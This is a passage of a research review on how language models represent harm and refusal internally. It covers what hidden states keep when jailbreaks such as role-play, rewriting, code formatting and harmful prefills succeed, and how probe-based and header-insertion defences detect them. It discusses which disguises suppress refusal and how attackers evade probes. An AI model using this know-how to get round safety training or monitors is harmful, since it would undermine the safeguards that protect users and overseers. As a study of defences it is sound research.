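Early layers mostly reflect the input, and signs of the coming response tend to appear in later layers. In Kazei's study of Qwen3-1.7B, a probe could tell from early layers, with high accuracy, whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended. Another probe, for whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, improved with depth and peaked in the last layer. Han and colleagues' best readings from before the answer also came from the last few layers.

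Earlier layers are sometimes a better place to look for an unspoken refusal than the deepest layer. At the last prompt token, the final hidden state is one matrix multiplication away from the probabilities of the first word, so a probe that detects refusal there may show little more than that "Sorry" was a likely first word, even if the model chose another. Signals from earlier layers are less closely tied to the first word, but later layers may change them or not use them.

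Whether a detector works can depend on which layers it uses. Jiang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on LLaVA with harmful requests written inside images. It reached an AUC of 0.83 with the selected layers, 0.64 with all layers, and 0.50, which is chance, with only the layers that were not selected.

Token position matters for a similar reason. When Han and colleagues let the model write a few tokens before probing it, the compliance probe improved but the harmful-request probe became much worse. Harm depends only on the request, so the new tokens add noise, but the first words of an answer are strong evidence of whether the model is complying. SafeSwitch therefore takes its harm reading before the answer begins and its compliance reading after three tokens. Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues' detector, uses the harm signal at the end of the instruction. Zhang and colleagues insert header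 tokens partway through an answer and take a reading there.

| Method | Label | Token position | Layer | Strongest claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (Arditi and colleagues) | Harmful or harmless prompt | A template token after the instruction | The layer with the best causal effect | Refusal is active, if its level in complying runs is close to that in refused ones |
| Logistic probe (Smith and colleagues) | Harmful or harmless prompt | End of the user's turn, or the maximum over all tokens | 20 in Gemma 2 9B | Harm is decodable |
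| Logistic probe (*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm*) | Model's response | End of the model's reasoning | Last | The coming refusal is decodable |
| Two neural probes (Han and colleagues) | Harm of the request; model's response | Last prompt token; third answer token | Last | Harm and coming compliance are decodable |
| Refusal words (Jiang and colleagues) | A few safe and unsafe prompts, used to choose layers | Last prompt token | 16 to 29 in LLaVA | Words for refusal or danger are decodable |
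| Autoencoder features (Joad and colleagues) | Refused harmful or answered benign | Token just before the answer | 9, 20 and 31 in Gemma-2-9B | Refusal is active, if the features cause refusal and fire in complying runs |
| Distance to earlier answers (Xu) | Text being written | First eight answer tokens | 9 in Llama-3.2-1B | The type of answer under way is decodable |

None of these methods can establish a latent safety prior on its own.

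### Checks on a detector

Held-out prompts test a probe more strictly when the harmful and harmless ones share alarming words, as in XSTest's "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos held out whole groups of such pairs, so that the probe couldn't rely on alarming words from its training prompts, and then tested it on prompts from other datasets. Formatting can also reveal which prompts are harmful. Smith and colleagues found that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in details such as closing brackets, and had to remove these differences. Even a well-tested probe may fail in a new setting. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* when they moved from short inputs to long ones.

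Researchers have to choose the layer without looking at the test data. If they try 30 layers and report the best test score, some of that score is luck. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can decline to act, avoids this by selecting layers using only the training data.

A *text-only baseline* shows whether the hidden state adds anything to the words of the prompt. The researcher trains a similar classifier on word counts alone and reports the probe's margin over it. In Kazei's study, all 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals came on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of them named a year, which a word-count classifier could use to predict refusal. The probe beat the best text-based classifier by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and by 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, but its 2.2-point margin on Llama 3.2 3B was within the noise. For harmful prompts, Tsatsos found that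 the probe's AUC was higher than the baseline's by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest and by 0.03 to 0.20 on the other datasets.

*Control labels* test whether the procedure would find a signal with any labels. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, which can fit its training data perfectly whatever the labels. The researchers therefore reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels, and counted the real result only if it beat the shuffled ones. Tsatsos instead used real labels unrelated to safety. Training a model further on another model's reasoning had rotated its safe-to-unsafe direction by up to 35°, but 38 directions computed from the unrelated labels rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation isn't evidence of damage specific to the model's safety representation.

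The remaining check is causal. In the experiment with 41 refusals and 29 compliant answers, the researchers also computed a difference-in-means direction between the two outcomes and added it while the model answered. This restored at most 7% of refusals at layer 12 and none at layer 27, where the outcome was easiest to read. At layer 12, a harm direction did restore refusals, though not selectively, and a random direction of the same length restored none. The outcome was decodable, but this direction had almost no control over it. (The logistic probe may have used information that the difference in means missed, so the model could still use that information in some other way.)

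A causal test should also examine the whole answer. When Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states towards refusal, every answer opened like a refusal, but only about a third were refusals. Supplying the opening words without changing the hidden state gave the same proportion, so the push seems to have controlled little beyond how the answer began.

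## What remains in the hidden states when a disguised request succeeds?

A harmful request can get past safety training if someone sets it inside a role-play, rewords it to sound innocent, formats it as code or adds a string of characters found by automated search. The disguise may keep the model from detecting the harm, or the model may detect the harm and answer anyway. As *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) points out, the output alone can't show which of these happened.

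The accounts predict different hidden states. If the disguise hides the harm, the harmfulness signal should fall to its level for a harmless request, and the refusal signal should fall too. If the model represents the request as harmful but this doesn't trigger a refusal, the harmfulness signal should stay high while the refusal signal falls. If the refusal signal also stayed high, that would suggest that some later computation overrode it.

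### Probes that flag disguised requests

Liu and colleagues make the broadest case that models represent a prompt's harmfulness internally. They studied seven open Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, training a small neural probe on each layer's hidden state at the last prompt token. The probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with up to 99% accuracy, and in Qwen3-4B the separation was already strong after the first layer. They then combined the hidden states of five to eight layers into one detector, and report that its accuracy stays above 94% under attack.

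Disguises that reframe a request's meaning cut refusals by 41% but lowered the performance of mid-layer probes by only 6%. Liu and colleagues call this mismatch the recognition–enforcement gap. On their account, the middle layers encode signs of harm, but the late layers, where they think safety training mainly acts, fail to turn those signs into a refusal.

This method doesn't justify the word "enforcement." Liu and colleagues don't claim that the model uses the features their probes detect, and if it doesn't use them, there is nothing for the late layers to enforce.

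A single signal can also produce the mismatch between the two percentages if the model refuses only when the projection is above 4.5 and the probe detects harm above 3.1. Suppose ten harmful prompts have projections evenly spaced from 4.6 to 7.3. A disguise that lowers each projection by 1.4 leaves five above the refusal threshold and all ten above the probe's, so refusals fall by half while the probe still detects every prompt.

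It is also unclear what these probes learned. Liu and colleagues trained them on 1,000 prompts for sexual images, labeled harmful, and 1,000 sentences about pleasant home life, labeled harmless. On three test sets of image prompts, which resemble the training data, the combined detector flagged no harmless examples. It did much worse on a mixed collection of tweets and other texts. Its accuracy there was about 84% in each of six models, but the reported precision and recall imply that about 84% of the texts were harmful, so flagging every text would have scored as well. They also imply that the detector flagged at least nine in ten of the harmless texts.

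This weakens one of the paper's main examples, in which the detector for Llama-3.1-8B flagged 91.1% of a set of disguised prompts. The same detector flagged roughly 96% of the harmless texts in the mixed collection. The 91.1% also covers all the disguised prompts, not just those the model answered. The 94% figure doesn't hold against attackers who know the detector. In the researchers' tests, they evaded a single-layer probe every time and the combined detector up to 58% of the time.

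### The drop in the late layers

Liu and colleagues also looked for the layers where a disguise takes effect. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, when the framing text came before the request, detection stayed high in early layers and fell sharply in deeper ones. When the framing came afterwards, it mostly disrupted the middle layers. They also measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of each disguised prompt and its plain version. In Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed around 0.7 to 0.8 through the early and middle layers, and for disguises that change the meaning it dropped below 0.6 after layer 25 of 28. They interpret this drop as the point where the model overrides refusal. But the last layers prepare the first word of the answer, so a prompt that the model refuses and one that it answers should differ there whether or not the model is overriding a refusal.

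In a forum post, Hoffend (2025) describes a similar late drop in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers. The experiment used 300 sets of three prompts: a baseline, a variant meant to be harmful, and a paraphrase of the baseline. At each layer, Hoffend computed

signal = distance(baseline, variant) − distance(baseline, paraphrase)

where distance is one minus the cosine. For plainly worded harmful requests, the signal grew through the network, peaked at layers 75 to 77 and then lost 6 to 13% of its strength. For the 60 disguised requests, it peaked at layer 66 and then lost 51%.

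One interpretation is that the model detects these requests and then overrides the signal. Hoffend lists three alternatives:

- Disguised prompts have an unusual structure, with extra wrapping text, and the model may process that structure differently whatever the content.
- The model may switch from treating the prompt as a harmful request to treating it as an instruction to follow.
- Disguised prompts may simply be less predictable text, and the late decline may reflect the model resolving its uncertainty.

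To choose between them, Hoffend proposes testing harmless requests in the same disguise, comparing disguised and plain versions of the same harmful request, and steering the hidden states. The post reports none of these tests.

In the one disguised example that the post prints, the baseline is already the harmful request and the variant adds text to it, so the distance between them reflects the disguise more than the harm. The post also gives no compliance rates, so the disguised requests may not have succeeded. Only one of the 300 prompts qualified as suppression on Hoffend's own score for a signal that appears early and disappears later.

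### Three disguises, three patterns

A single harm score can't show whether a disguise affects recognition or refusal. *HARC* measures them separately, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The researchers take a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from the prompt, much as Zhao and colleagues did. They then compute two more directions from hidden states averaged over the first 32 tokens of the answer:

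harm while answering = mean(harmful answers) − mean(harmless answers)

refusal while answering = mean(refusals) − mean(harmful answers)

The model normally refuses the harmful prompts, so the researchers obtained harmful answers by ablating the refusal direction.

In Llama-3.1-8B, three kinds of disguise had different effects on the harmfulness and refusal signals at layer 27 of 32. Persona framing, which gives the model a character to play, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. When the request was rewritten in innocent-sounding terms, the refusal signal was active, but the harmfulness signal was negative, lower than for ordinary harmless prompts. Code formatting suppressed both signals, and these requests lay close to harmless ones.

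The persona result fits the explanation that the model detects harm but doesn't act on it, and the code result fits the explanation that the disguise hides the harm. Neither explains the rewriting result, because it is unclear why the refusal signal would be active if the model no longer detects the harm, or why the model answers if that signal is active. The paper's general claim that successful disguises suppress the refusal direction doesn't cover this case.

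The pattern also changes with the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, requests formatted as code again looked harmless, but persona framing and rewriting left both signals at moderate to high levels. With those two disguises, too, the model seems to comply while its refusal signal is active.

All of these readings call for caution because the comparison includes no harmless requests in the same disguises. A persona prompt might score high on harmfulness because of the persona text itself. A rewritten request might score low because the rewriting changed what it asks for, in which case the low score could be partly accurate.

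The harm and refusal signals returned to varying degrees during the answer. In both models, answers to persona and rewritten requests scored high on harm and refusal, close to the scores for plain harmful requests. Answers to code-formatted requests reached a moderate level, distinct from that of harmless answers. In Llama, however, their refusal signal was negative in the late layers, so only the harm signal partly returned for this disguise.

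The harm result is less surprising than the high refusal score, because the text of a harmful answer is itself evidence of harm. The researchers computed the refusal direction by subtracting harmful answers from refusals, so a harmful answer should score low on it. Warnings within the answers might account for some of the high refusal score. The researchers plotted each group at the token where its signal peaked, so the result shows that the signals return at some point but doesn't show whether they stay high.

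### Evidence that the refusal signal itself falls

Other measurements suggest that a model does not continue to refuse internally while it answers. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed a refusal direction using the method of Arditi and colleagues, and found that its cosine similarity with the hidden state at the last token was markedly lower for disguised prompts. They did not measure harmfulness separately, so the hidden states may still have represented the harm, as Llama's seem to under persona framing. But their result conflicts with the active refusal signal that *HARC* reports for rewriting.

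Xie and colleagues then simulated disguise by fine-tuning models to refuse harmful requests while randomly removing (ablating) the refusal direction at different layers and tokens. Llama-3-8B originally answered 87.1% of code-formatted harmful requests. The same training without ablation reduced this to 46.7%, and with ablation it fell below 1%. A model that learns to refuse without its usual refusal direction must be relying on something else in the hidden state. That could be a trace of harm that remains under code formatting, or the code format itself. The researchers tested for excessive refusal with ordinary harmless prompts, which would probably not detect a model that had learned to refuse code-formatted requests in general. After training with ablation, Mistral-7B still answered 73.5% of the code-formatted harmful requests.

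*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that, in most models, successful disguises also significantly lowered the harmfulness signal measured at the end of the instruction. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. The disguises that lowered the signal most were not the most successful, so hiding the harm can't be the only way a disguise works. The study suggests that some disguises may instead strengthen the model's tendency to be helpful until it outweighs a harm the model has detected.

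*JailbreakLens* (2024) found that, among the techniques it compared, those that suppressed refusal signals more also tended to make prompts look safer in the model's representations. This is what you would expect if a weaker harm signal produced a weaker refusal signal, although a correlation across techniques doesn't establish which change comes first.

### Role-play with matched harmless requests

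A disguise changes much more in a prompt than its apparent harm, and most of these studies can't separate the two effects. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, addressed this by writing a harmless counterpart for every harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output. They placed both versions in the same role-play and subtracted the averages, which cancels much of what the role-play contributes to both. Let r be the difference between harmful and harmless requests without the role-play, and δ the difference with it. Their score is

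score = (δ·r) / |r|²

A score of 1 means the role-play leaves the difference at full strength along its original direction, and a score of 0 means none of it remains along that direction.

The role-plays reduced refusals from between 41.0% and 99.4%, depending on the model and test set, to between 0 and 10.4%. In the late layers of three models, the scores on one test set were:

| Effect of the role-play | Score at the request | Score at the assistant header |
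|---|---|---|
| Model stopped refusing | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Model still refused | not given here | 0.26–0.30 |

The difference between harmful and harmless requests remained strong in the hidden states at the request but mostly disappeared by the start of the answer. The header score was lower when the model stopped refusing, as expected if this signal contributes to refusal, but it was low even when the model still refused.

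The high score at the request is limited evidence of recognition, because hidden states there partly reflect the words themselves. The harmful and harmless requests use different words, so some of the difference would remain whatever the surrounding text, with or without the role-play. The low score at the header doesn't have this problem, because the header tokens are identical in both versions.

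For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts also included a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked. Gemma-2-9B had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the header.

Chowdhury and colleagues then tested whether these header states affect behaviour. They added the missing difference, r − δ, back to the header's hidden states at one layer without changing the prompt. With the best settings, the model refused every harmful request in the group. But they had computed the direction from those same requests, and they treat this test as exploratory.

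The fictional scenario is one part of the role-play. When prompts used it without a persona, subtracting the average change it makes to the header states made harmful answers to new requests less frequent in all four models. But refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 87.4 in Gemma-2-9B. The subtraction can restore refusal here, but it acts as a general push towards refusing, especially in Gemma.

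The researchers used patching to locate the fictional scenario's effect more precisely. In Llama-3.1-8B, they took the outputs of three attention heads from a run without the scenario and inserted them into a run with it. The rate of harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points, and patching random groups of heads did not have this effect. The scenario therefore acts partly through these heads' outputs at the header. The researchers say this doesn't establish that the heads work by changing the score in the table.

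### Training harm and refusal to rise together

If a disguise succeeds because harm no longer leads to refusal, then strengthening the link should make the model refuse again. *HARC* tests a way to do this by fine-tuning a small set of added weights. Let p(harm) be the cosine between the hidden state at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and p(ref) the cosine between the hidden state at the template token and the refusal direction. The coupling loss is

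loss for a harmful request = max(0, 0.5 − p(harm)) + max(0, 0.5 − p(ref))

loss for a harmless request = max(0, p(harm)) + max(0, p(ref))

Reducing the loss pushes both cosines to at least 0.5 for harmful requests and to zero or below for harmless ones. In an invented example, a harmful request with p(harm) = 0.4 and p(ref) = −0.1 has a loss of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, mostly from the missing refusal signal. The researchers apply the same loss to the first 32 answer tokens to catch cases where signs of harm appear only during the answer. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

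The researchers report that average attack success fell 4.67-fold for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75-fold for Qwen2.5-7B. Attack success here means the average rating for harmful compliance, not the share of requests answered. Another model rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1.

| Disguise | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
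| Rewriting | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| Fictional scenes | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| Code formatting | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Average | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |

Much of the fall does not depend on the coupling. On three of these disguises (all but fictional scenes), training with only the two further terms lowered Llama's average from 0.492 to 0.233, and adding the coupling lowered it to 0.120. Qwen's average fell from 0.631 to 0.400 with the two terms alone and to 0.173 with the coupling added. The coupling therefore removed roughly half of what remained after the more conventional training.

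The coupled training also made refusals more selective. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, the original Llama refused 10.9%, a version with plain refusal training 23.9%, and the coupled version 3.5%. This is reasonable evidence that a model can use the harm signal to refuse disguised requests. It doesn't show that the original model was already using it, because the training changes how the model represents these requests.

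Code formatting improved least. The researchers argue that the hidden states for code-formatted requests are nearly at right angles to both directions, which leaves the loss with almost nothing to amplify. But the gradient of the cosine with respect to a hidden state h has length √(1 − cos²)/|h|, which for a given |h| is largest when the cosine is zero. A more likely reason is that what the model learned from plainly worded harmful requests did not carry over to requests it represents as harmless.

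### What remains depends on the disguise

The evidence so far on optimised strings concerns only refusal. For example, Arditi and colleagues found that such strings reduced the refusal component in Qwen 1.8B. *TERM* (2026) tests a defence that edits hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B without using a refusal direction. After the edit, harmful prompts with optimised strings moved towards the refusal direction, and the shift was still visible in the final layer. Harmless prompts from XSTest moved away from it. The edit therefore selectively restores some of the refusal signal, but neither result shows whether the hidden states represented the harm before the edit.

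For persuasion, the best evidence is still Latent Guard, which detected harm in most of the persuasive requests that Qwen2 had failed to refuse.

| Disguise | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Account that fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona or role-play | Largely kept | Weakened in most measurements, moderate to high in Qwen2.5-7B | Harm registered, not acted on |
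| Persuasion | Present in most cases | Low overall in disguised requests | Harm registered, not acted on |
| Rewriting | Negative in Llama-3.1-8B, moderate to high in Qwen2.5-7B | Active in both | Neither, without further tests |
| Code formatting | Near the harmless level | Near the harmless level | Harm not registered until the answer |
| Optimised strings | Not measured separately | Weakened | Undecided |

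A decodable harm signal is therefore common but not universal, and a refusal signal that stays active up to the start of the answer is rarer. The clearest examples of the latter are rewritten requests in both models and persona-framed requests in Qwen2.5-7B. These all come from one study, which did not test harmless requests in the same disguises.

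## Does the signal last while the model is writing a harmful answer?

A model's hidden states may carry a harm signal when it reads a request but lose it as the model's own answer takes up more of the context. Most of the readings for disguised requests come from tokens before the answer, so they can't show whether this happens. To study the signal during the answer, researchers begin the assistant's turn with harmful text, called a prefill, and let the model continue. The harmful request is stated plainly, but most models still continue the harmful answer.

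### Shallow alignment

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* explains this by where in an answer safety training has its effect. The researchers paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and ran each pair through a chat model and its base model, the version before safety training. At every token of the answer, they compared the two models' predictions for the next token:

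D = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the chat model's probability for token x, q(x) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. With only two possible tokens, D is 1.76 if the chat model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.1. If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, D is only 0.02.

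In both Llama and Gemma, D was much higher over the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts the next token much as the base model would. The researchers call this *shallow alignment*.

Ordinary refusals also depend heavily on their opening words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. In chat models, the rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the researchers supplied more harmful opening tokens.

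Training does little to teach a model to refuse later in an answer. People who write sample answers don't begin a harmful answer and then decline. Other training methods score answers that the model writes itself, but a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely writes a harmful opening that could be penalised.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how training updates the model. Training on a sample refusal minimises

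loss = −Σ ln p(next refusal token | request, refusal so far)

At each token, training raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, this factor is 0.98. If it gives a later word 0.95, because the earlier words make it predictable, the factor is 0.05. Training therefore changes the opening most, and the rest of the refusal relies on the model's existing tendency to continue the text it has started.

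Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for the start of training, assuming the base model becomes nearly certain of each later token. When they measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. At that level the push is still about half its maximum, so the mechanism probably accounts for only part of the concentration. The probabilities rose the same way for harmful answers, which helps explain why those answers also tend to continue.

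Different training can affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. For tokens at positions 20 to 100, a staged training method raised this measure from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. But *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

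All of this concerns the words a model is likely to write, but its hidden states could still carry signs of harm hundreds of tokens into an answer.

### Re-inserting the assistant header

Refusal training places refusals directly after the assistant header. Any-Depth Alignment (Zhang et al., ICLR 2026) proposes inserting the header again in the middle of an answer.

The researchers used a deliberately misaligned GPT model to write long harmful answers, averaging over 3,500 tokens, to requests from four test sets. They prefilled each chat model's response with the opening of one of these answers, up to 2,500 tokens, and searched the next 50 tokens for a refusal. On one test set, a 25-token prefill cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens.

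The first variant of the method uses the model's own refusals and needs no training:

1. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, make a copy of the answer in progress.
2. Insert the assistant header at the end of the copy.
3. Let the model write up to 20 more tokens there.
4. If they contain a refusal, show it to the user and stop. Otherwise discard the copy and continue the original answer.

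With this procedure, most of the well-aligned models refused over 95% of the time at all depths. Claude's hosted interface gives no access to the header, so the researchers approximated it with an extra assistant message. Claude then refused at least 90% of the time at depths where it otherwise refused 0 to 15% of the time.

In the prefill test, inserting tokens that contain no refusal clearly recovers refusal, but this doesn't show that a signal lasted through the answer. The plainly worded request is still in the context, and these models nearly always refuse such a request when a header follows it. The second header may simply restart the model at the point where its safety training works.

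Disguised requests are a better test because the model did not refuse them at the first header. On Llama-3.1-8B, four kinds of disguised prompt succeeded 72% of the time on average, but only 7.5% of the time when a header check was run every 25 tokens. The harmful text already written probably contributed to the new refusals, although repeated checks also give the model many chances to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues also used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to examine features linked to refusal in Gemma 2. On one harmful example, these features were almost inactive throughout the harmful answer, then activated strongly at the inserted header. This is a single example, and the transcoder was trained on the base model. *HARC*, by contrast, found high refusal scores within answers to some disguised requests.

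### A probe on the inserted header

The second variant classifies the answer so far as harmful or benign without waiting for the model to write a refusal. It inserts the header, reads the hidden state of one header token at one layer, and applies a logistic probe to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the token is "assistant" and the layer is 15. A check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, because the model has already processed the earlier text.

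The training set contained about 20,000 benign and 10,000 harmful conversations, and the validation set was a tenth that size. Zhang and colleagues cut each answer to 500 tokens and took a reading every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 training examples. The probes exceeded 99.5% validation accuracy across model families, compared with about 67% for labelling everything benign.

Probes on the last ordinary token of the answer did worse than probes on the inserted header in every model family. In two-dimensional plots of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states, harmful and benign examples overlap before the answer begins. As the answer grows, they separate at the inserted header but become more mixed at ordinary tokens. The plots discard most of the information in a hidden state, so the probes are the stronger evidence.

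Part of this gap could arise because ordinary tokens vary, while the inserted token is always the same. But an inserted newline is also always the same, and in Llama-3.1-8B it gave a much weaker signal than the header tokens. The researchers infer that evidence of harm from the preceding text collects in the header tokens, which fits Leong and colleagues' account of template tokens. But the inserted tokens might also create part of the signal that the probe detects.

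The empirical results in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) don't count as evidence either way, because Mitra added a note in November 2026 saying that errors in the evaluation code leave them unsupported. The paper had reported that a probe on the first few generated tokens could detect prefilled answers almost perfectly, which seemed to contradict the earlier poor results for ordinary tokens.

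The header probe could do very well on the test prefills by recognising the style of the model that wrote them, without detecting harm. According to the paper's appendix, the same misaligned GPT model wrote the prefills and the harmful training answers, while the benign training answers came from two public collections. Only the requests in the tests were new, although Zhang and colleagues describe the tests as out of distribution.

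The disguised requests reduce this concern, because the tested models wrote their own answers to them. On one test set, the probe still flagged 95.0 to 98.5% of cases, depending on the model.

### The same harm is visible in the text

The most detailed results for prefills are for Gemma-2-9B at a depth of 500 tokens. The ranges cover the four test sets:

| Method | What it relies on | Harmful answers stopped |
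|---|---|---|
| No defence | Gemma's usual behaviour | 0–1.3% |
| Deeper safety training | Retraining on refusals in mid-answer | 47.0–61.3% |
| Self-check | Asking Gemma if its answer was harmful | 95.0–99.2% |
| Header, then generation | A new refusal from Gemma | 79.2–93.6% |
| Header probe | Gemma's hidden state | 99.7–100% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Text alone | 91.0–94.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | Text alone | 95.6–99.6% |

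The probe rarely flagged harmless material. Its false-positive rate was at most 1.8% on seven standard tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, and 0.4% on the harmless prompts in XSTest. On the same XSTest prompts, the rate was 6.2% for the header with generation, 1.3% for Llama Guard and 8.6% for Granite Guardian.

The last two rows show Llama Guard and Granite Guardian, separate models from Meta and IBM that read the request and the answer but have no access to Gemma's hidden states. Granite Guardian came within about four percentage points of the probe on every test set. After 500 tokens of harmful instructions, the harm is plain from the text, so hidden states that represent what the text is about contain enough information for the probe. The probe's score shows that Gemma represents the harm in the answer, but this information isn't concealed, since Gemma usually reports the harm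 when asked.

### When the probe works but refusal doesn't return

The two variants gave different results on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason before it answers. Re-inserting the header restored refusals less well than it did in the better-aligned models, but the probe stayed near 100% at every depth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that "safety signals persist even when not verbalized", and describe DeepSeek's innate safety representation as strong.

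The first of these conclusions is sound if "safety signal" means information about harm, which a probe can decode from DeepSeek's hidden states at the header. The result does not show an active refusal signal, because the researchers trained the probe to distinguish harmful answers from benign ones. It also does not show that refusal is easy to recover, since the attempt to recover it was the less successful part of the work.

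DeepSeek may have more recoverable refusal than this test could detect, because a model that usually reasons at length might need more than 20 tokens to reach a refusal. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that the self-check fails on reasoning models because those models need long outputs to do well.

The paper gives exact figures for a similar mismatch in other models. These are average success rates for four kinds of disguised prompt on 50 requests, where a prompt succeeds if the defence never flags or refuses the answer:

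| Model | No defence | Header, then generation | Header probe | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The header helps less in models where disguised prompts succeed more often without any defence, but the probe's accuracy hardly changes. In Ministral-8B, the probe missed 2% of the cases, while the model failed to refuse at any header in 60% of them. A harm probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how readily a model will refuse, and it gives little evidence of whether safety training produced the signal the probe detects. Granite Guardian, which uses only the text, did better than the probe on four of the five models.

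### After fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the probe still works after further training. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2-7B on ordinary instructions and, separately, on harmful answers.

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions undid most of the deeper safety training. After 50 steps, that version of Gemma refused only 10% of the time when it was 100 tokens into a harmful answer, down from 90%. The header probe still flagged more than 99% of harmful answers after 1,000 steps. After fine-tuning on harmful answers instead, it flagged about 90% in Gemma and nearly 100% in Llama-2.

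The prefilled text is the same before and after fine-tuning, so these results show that the models still represent the same text in much the same way. Disguised requests are a harder test, because the fine-tuned model writes the answer itself. After Gemma was fine-tuned for 500 steps on ordinary instructions, one kind of disguised prompt got past the probe 50% of the time, up from 2% before. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, at most 20% got past. In Llama-2, no kind of disguised prompt got past more than 18% of the time after either type of fine-tuning.

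It seems odd that harmless training would impair a harm probe more than harmful training. The scoring may explain this, because it counts a prompt as successful whenever no check flags the answer, even if the answer contains nothing harmful. Gemma may have written vaguer or less harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning, leaving the probe less to detect. We can't tell from the reported rates whether this or a weaker harm signal explains the result.

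### Why a strong harm signal doesn't stop the answer

The header experiments show that a model can represent harm and still fail to refuse, but they don't explain why. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, published in July 2026, Alex Kwon investigated this with short affirmative prefills. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful prompt without a prefill and only 3% with one. A probe gave an average harm score of 0.975 to the harmful prompts the model complied with, 0.966 to those it refused, and 0.055 to benign prompts. Three other models with up to 3.8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

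Kwon measured the harm score at the last token of the prompt, before the prefill begins, so the prefill couldn't have changed it, as the paper states. The score shows that the model had detected strong harm before it complied, so a failure to detect the harm can't explain the compliance. However, the score doesn't show that the signal lasted into the answer.

The signal has some influence when the prefill is weak. In the test with a milder opening, which produced 41 refusals and 29 compliant answers, the harm score predicted which prompts Qwen would refuse with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer. Prompt length and alarming words did not explain this. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the model uses the harm signal and that a strong prefill outweighs it.

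Kwon also tried to follow the signal into the answer. At the first answer token, the projection onto the harm direction was 2.80 without a prefill and 0.22 with one. This drop isn't a clean measure of how much of the signal remains, because the projection partly reflects which words occupy the position. A harmless opening about a fun fact lowered it further, to −0.82.

Interventions gave clearer results. Kwon added the harm direction to hidden states at different points in the answer and counted how often refusals returned:

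| Where the harm direction was added | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| First answer position only | 9% |
| First half (the prefill and about seven more tokens) | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole answer | 41% |

Whether the model refuses therefore depends on a short stretch at the start of the answer, longer than one token, which is consistent with shallow alignment. In a related run over the whole answer, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals and random directions of the same length restored 14%, so some of the effect comes from disruption alone. Fully replacing the hidden state at the start of the answer restored every refusal, but so did a replacement taken from benign prompts.

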